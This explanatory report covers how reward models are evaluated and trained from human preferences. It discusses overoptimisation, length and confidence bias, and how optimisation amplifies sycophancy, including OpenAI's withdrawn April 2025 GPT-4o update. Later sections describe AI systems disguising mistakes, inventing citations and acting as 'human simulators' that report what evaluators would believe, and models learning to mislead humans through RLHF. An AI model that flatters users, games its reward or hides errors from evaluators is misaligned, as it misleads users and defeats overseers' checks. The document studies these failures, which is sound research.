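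| Type of question | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small, so each figure could be off by four to eight points, and the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing. The proprietary model is about four times as large. It probably also learnt from voters much like those in the test, which would give it an advantage unrelated to how well it judges answers.

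No model can predict every choice, because raters disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. A system trained to write marking criteria for each query picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time on new pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on accuracy and concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

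A model can match individual experts' choices more often than two experts agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair of reports, 83% of experts prefer one and 17% prefer the other. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, because 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72, but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match 83% of individual choices. Now suppose instead that experts all agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two experts would still agree about 72% of the time, but no model could do better than that. The limit on a model's accuracy is therefore somewhere between 71% and 83%. In either case, three experts would all agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% observed, so three ratings per pair can't narrow the range. The system may have been anywhere from 6 to 17 points short of the limit.

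Software can agree with a group better than the group's members agree with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, and two of them gave the same score 58% of the time on average. An automatic judge matched the majority's score 68% of the time. A majority verdict is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match, and the judge's higher figure doesn't mean that it sees what is in an image better than a person does. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests ratings of scientific figures, warns against drawing that conclusion from a similar gap. Its best AI system came within one point of the average rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time.

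### Picking the correct answer

Researchers need questions with an answer key to test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the same models on votes and on correctness. For votes, they used 16,038 comparisons from LM Arena's website, then called Chatbot Arena. For correctness, they had AI systems answer exam, maths and coding questions 32 times each, then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same system. The models in the table are now old, but few studies have measured both.

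| Method of choosing | Matches the human vote | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 67.3% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% |

The models that predicted votes best also did best on correctness, but the two skills don't always go together. Llama-3-OffsetBias was worse at predicting votes than simply picking the longer answer, yet it was one of the best at finding correct answers. Its developers had designed its training data to remove biases.

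Newer models do better on correctness. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It scored 84.6% on factual accuracy, where the wrong answers can be fluent and detailed, such as an explanation of cricket that included an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The same model scored only 66.3% on whether an answer had followed a precise instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, even though a computer program can check this without judging anything.

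Judging whether an AI system has finished a computer task is another test with a definite answer. In *OSReward* (2026), the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just short of the 90% that developers commonly want before using a judge in training. The weakest judges scored about 20 points lower.

A reward model that predicts votes well can still rank AI systems differently from an answer key. Li and colleagues ranked 18 leading systems by their benchmark results and again by their reward-model scores on open-ended questions. With the proprietary reward model, the rank correlation was 0.77 for coding, 0.70 for expert knowledge and 0.57 for maths, where the model predicted voters best. With the public model, which was worse at predicting voters, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.46. The benchmark questions differed from the open-ended ones, so some of the disagreement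 may come from testing different skills.

### Which test predicts a better system?

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they want to use it to train a better chatbot. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of a small system, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. The best copy finished 38 rating points above the original system, enough to win about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

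The best predictor of a copy's rating was how accurately its reward model had predicted votes. In the published scores, ratings correlated at about 0.71 with accuracy on votes and 0.60 with accuracy on correct answers, but nine models are too few to establish that the difference is real. The comparison also favours votes, because the ratings were themselves based on votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, accuracy on votes predicted them slightly less well, and accuracy on correct answers predicted them as well as before.

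Malik and colleagues instead measured the outcome with benchmarks. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one system, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. Recognising good answers is useful for choosing among existing ones.

A higher RewardBench 2 score did not reliably lead to better results in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a system called Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average benchmark score of 54.1. Nine reward models that shared Tulu's origins and had suitable training data raised its average to about 60, whether they had scored 50% or 69% on RewardBench 2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17, at 72.9%, was built on a different system. It was the best at picking from 16 answers, but training with it raised Tulu's average only to 54.5.

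Tests based on human votes were no better at predicting the results of training. This finding supports the doubts in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) about judging reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of preferences. An accurate reward model may fail to improve a system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that a good system often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model.

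### Length and confidence

A rule as superficial as always picking the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes, a higher share than five of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. But it picked the correct answer only 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time on coding questions, where working programs tended to be shorter.

The 14-point gap doesn't isolate bias, though. The votes compared answers from different AI systems, and better systems may also write more. The correctness test compared answers from a single system, where a long answer may mean the system was struggling. Longer answers can also contain more of what a person needs. To measure the effect of length alone, a researcher would have to add words without adding anything useful and see how the scores change.

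Reward models differ widely in how much they favor longer answers. Frick and colleagues looked separately at pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. Starling-RM-34B matched people's choices in only 39% of these pairs, although it matched 63% of votes overall. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched 63% in these pairs but only 59% overall. If people preferred the shorter answer in about 40% of all pairs, then Starling picked the longer one in roughly 71% of pairs, compared with 60% for the voters, and Nemotron picked it in 49%, which shows almost no preference for length.

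Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied a widely used set of preferences collected by Anthropic. They gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. This raised the best model's ROC-AUC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to 0.84. No model had reached 0.74 without the extra information. Each feature, including length, had only a weak effect alone, and they mattered mostly in combination. The models got better at predicting raters, but this doesn't show that they became better judges of quality.

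A confident tone could have the same kind of effect, but neither Frick and colleagues' test nor RewardBench 2 isolates it. Suppose that when two answers differ only in tone, 60% of raters pick the confident one over the hedged one. Under the loss formula, a well-fitted model gives confidence a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Suppose also that raters notice a factual error often enough that 57% would pick the correct answer if both had the same tone. Being correct is then worth only 0.28, so a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to sound confident.

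### Biased raters or a badly fitted model?

How a developer should fix a reward model that gives high scores to long, wrong answers depends on whether the raters also favor those answers. If they do, fitting their choices more closely will reproduce the mistake, so the developer needs better raters or an answer key. More data or a better model may help if only the model makes the mistake.

The most direct test is to show people and the model the same pairs of answers. Suppose the longer answer is wrong in 100 pairs. If people pick it 30 times and the model 60, the error comes mostly from the model. If both pick it 60 times, the model has probably learned the error from the raters. If people pick it 60 times and the model 75, the raters are biased and the model has amplified their bias.

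*IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models for video by making particular aspects of videos worse in controlled ways, then checking whether people and the models could pick the better version. People picked it between 84% and 100% of the time, depending on the change, and beat the best reward model on every change, though on two of them the lead was small enough to be chance. People had no shared blind spot here that the models could have copied, so the errors came from the models. People were much less consistent when they compared ordinary videos from different generators, agreeing with one another only 59.4% of the time.

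Another method is to hold the raters' choices fixed and change the model. Malik and colleagues built reward models on different language models and had them score answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked text from its own underlying language model somewhat higher than other reward models did. This held even when the reward models had learnt from the same preference data, so the raters can't have been the cause.

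The responses that reward models score highest and lowest can reveal other errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten reward models score every word or word fragment they could represent, up to about 256,000 each, as an answer. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder". Others ranked the words very differently despite similar training, and the models generally overvalued common words. Several also gave low scores to the names of groups of people, such as "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training the models to avoid harm. Raters reject hateful answers because of the hatred, but a model may learn to give low scores to the names of the groups those answers mention.

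Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, which lets researchers compare the models' reasons with a rater's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–30% of correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one smaller model. In one example, a person rejected an account of the French Revolution because it was inaccurate. The model also rejected it, but wrote that both accounts were factually correct and the other was better organised. The model would probably choose wrongly if the inaccurate account were the better organised one.

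These percentages may be too high, because an AI judged whether each critique matched a person's, and two people can have different good reasons for the same choice. But training on human critiques as well as choices also made the models' choices more accurate, which suggests that many of the flaws were real.

### When preference is the best evidence

For some requests, the rater approval that a reward model predicts is close to what the user wants. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost a job. No answer key, word count or fact check could settle which message is more comforting. People's reactions are the best evidence available, although a rater's reaction is only a guess at the friend's. The same applies to whether a joke is funny or an explanation is easy to follow.

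Raters also tend to disagree more about matters of taste. In the study of research reports, agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in preference. If 60% of people like short replies and 40% like long ones, a standard reward model scores short replies slightly higher for everybody, and 40% of people get the kind they like less. A model given each person's past choices could do better, as ChatGPT did when given the film judge's earlier ratings.

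A formula that stands in for people's judgment can be less accurate than the judgment itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared people's ratings of filmed robots with scores from hand-written formulas. One formula rewarded a humanoid robot for staying upright and moving forward, and the robot earned points for movement that raters didn't regard as walking. The raters judged more accurately whether it could walk. In another set of films, a robot arm had to touch a person with a tool. Raters scored it higher than the formula did because it reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool had made contact.

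## What happens when a system is optimised for predicted approval

A robot arm that only seems to touch its target does little harm if it appears in a single film. It matters more once a developer trains the robot on the raters' scores, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not it deserved the score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a developer selects or trains for a high predicted verdict.

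Developers optimise for predicted approval in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a system writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This doesn't change the system. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the system after each batch of scored answers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After enough rounds, the system may write answers it would almost never have written at the start.

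### Measuring the distance from the starting system

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by how far the new system's answers have moved from the old system's. The standard measure is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL = sum over all answers y of P_new(y) × ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y)).

The ratio is how many times more likely the new system is to give an answer than the old one, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new system's answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a system used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37.

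For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Suppose an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the system might write. To win, it has to beat n − 1 others, so best-of-n makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single attempt would. With ten attempts, an answer that beats 99% of the others becomes about nine times as likely, and one that beats only half becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

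KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

as long as no two answers tie. That is 1.40 for ten answers, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

### When more pressure makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answers change as a language model is optimised more strongly for predicted approval. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model to get high scores from a small reward model, and compared those scores with the gold model's scores for the same answers.

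The small model's scores kept rising. The gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, which is *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 answers, then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

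Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, so that the gain in quality is d(1 − 0.25d), and suppose the predicted gain is d. These numbers are invented, but the quality curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Predicted gain | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
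| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. Sampling ten answers gives 83% of the possible improvement, and sampling 1,000 loses only 5% of the peak. Someone who samples a few dozen answers with a reward model like this one therefore has little to worry about. But the predicted scores don't show where the peak is, because they rise all the way down the table.

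Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage, so a KL divergence of 10 can be too much for best-of-n but too little for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same predicted score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a system close to where it started. In these experiments the penalty did no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues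 warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Independent noise in the scores would slow the gain in quality but not reverse it, as in the simple model of verdicts. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in quality comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep giving higher scores for length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, and the training data contains no comparisons that would correct the reward model.

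Fresh comparisons of the new answers should therefore help. If the best formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gain. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

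Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the best answer first. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who describe conditions under which quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation makes more common.

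The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself a model of human preferences, so the experiment measures how far a predicted verdict can drift from the verdict it predicts. If the gold model gave high scores to confident mistakes, those scores could have risen while accuracy fell. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did measure accuracy, in a model trained to answer legal questions. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and more legal jargon.

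### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a share p of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. However the developer uses the data, the average gain in quality can't exceed

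σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The part about data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so no one could do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and this bound grows very slowly with N. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because a budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers.

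Suppose σ is 1, p is 1% and the developer has 50,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 1,000, and the gain can't exceed 3.7 however large the KL budget is. The limit stops rising once the budget reaches 6.9, which corresponds to sampling about 2,700 answers. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is 4.3, only 15% higher.

When the budget and the data are both large, a developer can achieve at least 71% of this limit by comparing every pair in a group of √(2M) answers. The comparisons show how the whole group ranks, so the developer can pick the best relevant answer.

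To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues again used a reward model as the gold standard, this time with 70 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LM Arena's users, and the gold model compared the answers in pairs. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

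For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The first two are too close to choose between from the smallest model's results alone. For the larger reward models, √(ln M) fitted better than ln M when the gold model's choices contained no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly looser but had much the same shape.

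Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling it from 2.5 would take about 130 billion comparisons. A company that already has many ratings should expect little benefit from collecting more of the same kind.

The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula predicts only that the gain stops growing. Whether quality then falls depends on the reward model's errors.

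Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the rule with human raters or by training a language model. They note that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a system directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. So dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

More comparisons can't help if raters prefer a worse answer, and they may prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong.

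Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes it more common. They assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence. The new probability of each answer is then proportional to

old probability × e^(t × score),

where t is the strength of the optimisation. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of answers that agree is

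covariance of A and e^(t × score) / average of e^(t × score),

with both calculated over the starting system's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(t × score) than corrections.

Suppose a user believes something false, and 30% of the starting system's answers agree with it. The reward model scores those answers 1 and corrections 0.5. At optimisation strength 1, agreeing answers have a weight of 0.3 × e^1, or 0.82, and corrections have a weight of 0.7 × e^0.5, or 1.15. Agreement rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 1.15), or 41%. At strength 4, it rises to 76%. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from stronger optimisation.

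Moderately biased raters are enough to produce a gap of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model learns this gap when 62% of raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction.

Optimisation also has very little to amplify when the starting system almost always corrects the mistake. If only 1% of its answers had agreed, the same scores would raise agreement to 1.6% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 4.

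Average scores are enough to predict the effect of weak optimisation, but the effect of strong optimisation depends mostly on the very highest scores. Suppose that corrections still score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is so charming that it scores 2, so that agreeing answers average only 0.2. Agreement falls from 30% to 28% at strength 0.5 but rises to 95% at strength 4, where nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who tested only the weaker setting would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

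How often raters prefer agreement isn't quite enough to predict whether a reward model will score agreeing answers above corrections on average. The gap between the average scores depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement, so a few cases where they strongly reject it can outweigh many where they mildly prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters pick the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% pick it in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so a well-fitted reward model would give corrections the higher average score.

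Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

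As predicted, sycophancy under best-of-n sampling rose with n on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model that showed the preference also picked the answers. But the researchers had measured the preference on a different language model's answers, so it does seem to carry over from one system to another. A system was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

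These results don't mean that optimisation usually makes a system more sycophantic. On most of the questions, the reward models favoured the correction.

### Do users prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage.

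The supportive replies also made participants more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chats and by more in the imagined cases. Participants were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10% in the live chats and 21–28% in the imagined cases. They therefore gave more approval to replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship, though nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts.

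The comparison chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Many people would dislike that even if they didn't want flattery. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as support.

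In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several points of view without taking sides. They gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, so that only their responses to the user's views differed. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

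People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So a pleasant conversation can raise a single overall rating even when the user doesn't think the advice was better.

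Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a difference that a rating given at the end of a conversation can't measure.

Personal advice has no answer key, so it is hard to say how much accuracy people give up for agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured accuracy and approval separately for the same four chatbots, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The study measured accuracy by having a simulated user keep arguing for a wrong answer,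 and approval by having 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first chatbot | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
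| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Accuracy among those three ranged from 9% to 60%, but their ratings hardly differed. The ordinary chatbot was already very agreeable, and making it more agreeable did not raise its ratings. In this experiment, a developer training for high ratings would have had a strong reason to avoid the most accurate chatbot and almost no reason to prefer the second most accurate to the least accurate.

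The participants never saw the chatbots give way on a factual question, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to keep the tone the same throughout their experiment, and their results suggest that agreement matters regardless of tone. But if tone accounts for much of the gap, a developer could recover some approval by correcting people more gently.

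In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of four chatbots. An AI grader rated the final emails, and their quality didn't differ detectably between the chatbots. Sycophancy may do little harm when the task is easy and people can see for themselves what needs fixing.

People may also value agreement less once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied users' discussions of ChatGPT. Some welcomed the validation, but one user called it "really annoying" and wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

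### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on this kind of approval. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

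One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

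The thumbs ratings came from the same people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such raters favour agreement more than independent raters do, because people who hold a false belief are likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but the GPT-4o episode is consistent with it.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will score better on these measures, just as it did in training.

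Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went by users' approval rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

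### Taking agreement out of the score

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training. Whenever a user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with it. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

penalty = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × score) for agreeing answers / the same average for corrections),

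or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at any strength. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, and agreement stays at 30%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained system least, as measured by KL divergence. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was there before training, so a developer who wants less than 30% needs a larger penalty.

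Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a system with it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from a reward model's scores and found that best-of-n sampling then produced less sycophancy.

The penalty relies on software that detects agreement, and that software is another proxy. Agreement can be as subtle as leaving out facts that would embarrass the user, and a strongly optimised system may drift towards forms the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the system to contradict people who are right. This is feasible for factual questions with an answer key, but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot has heard only one side.

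## Answers that evaluators cannot easily check

A developer can penalise a mistake only if somebody can find it. Suppose 30% of the programs a system writes contain a bug that raters can't see, and raters approve 80% of the programs with the bug and 80% of those without it. The best forecast for every program is an 80% chance of approval. Somebody who hears that forecast should still think there is a 30% chance of a bug. Hiring more raters or fitting a better reward model won't help, because the verdicts don't depend on whether the bug is there.

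*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a simple case. An answer with invented references looks just like one with real references until someone checks them, and people who collect preference data usually skip this check because it is expensive.

Training can remove the mistakes that raters notice by teaching a system either to correct them or to disguise them. Suppose 40 of a system's 100 answers are wrong, and raters approve every correct answer and 20 of the wrong ones. Training might teach the system to get the other 20 right, so that 80 answers are correct, or to disguise those 20 mistakes, so that only 60 are. Raters approve all 100 answers in both cases. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, also rises from 50% to 100% in both cases because only hidden mistakes remain, so the two can be told apart only by checking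 the answers against ground truth.

### Reporting the facts or reporting what people would believe

A system sometimes has information about a mistake that its evaluators can't see, so they might ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why the answer may not help them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the owner prefers plans whose predicted videos look good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video, the system has to work out that the thief will tamper with the camera, so it has the information the owner needs.

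The owner could train an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using examples from simple situations where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these examples. A *direct translator* states what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

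Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 980. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and asked how to get a direct translator even when every label is right. Their example is a thought experiment, and they claimed only that nobody could rule out real systems turning into human simulators. Extra cameras and more attentive people might help, but the system would then search for plans that fool them too.

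With a standard reward model there is no such doubt, because it is a human simulator by design.

### Training small models on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time judged it correct, and the automatic reward used in place of that person's judgment during training.

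The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The correct answers for the first task came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and those for the second came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

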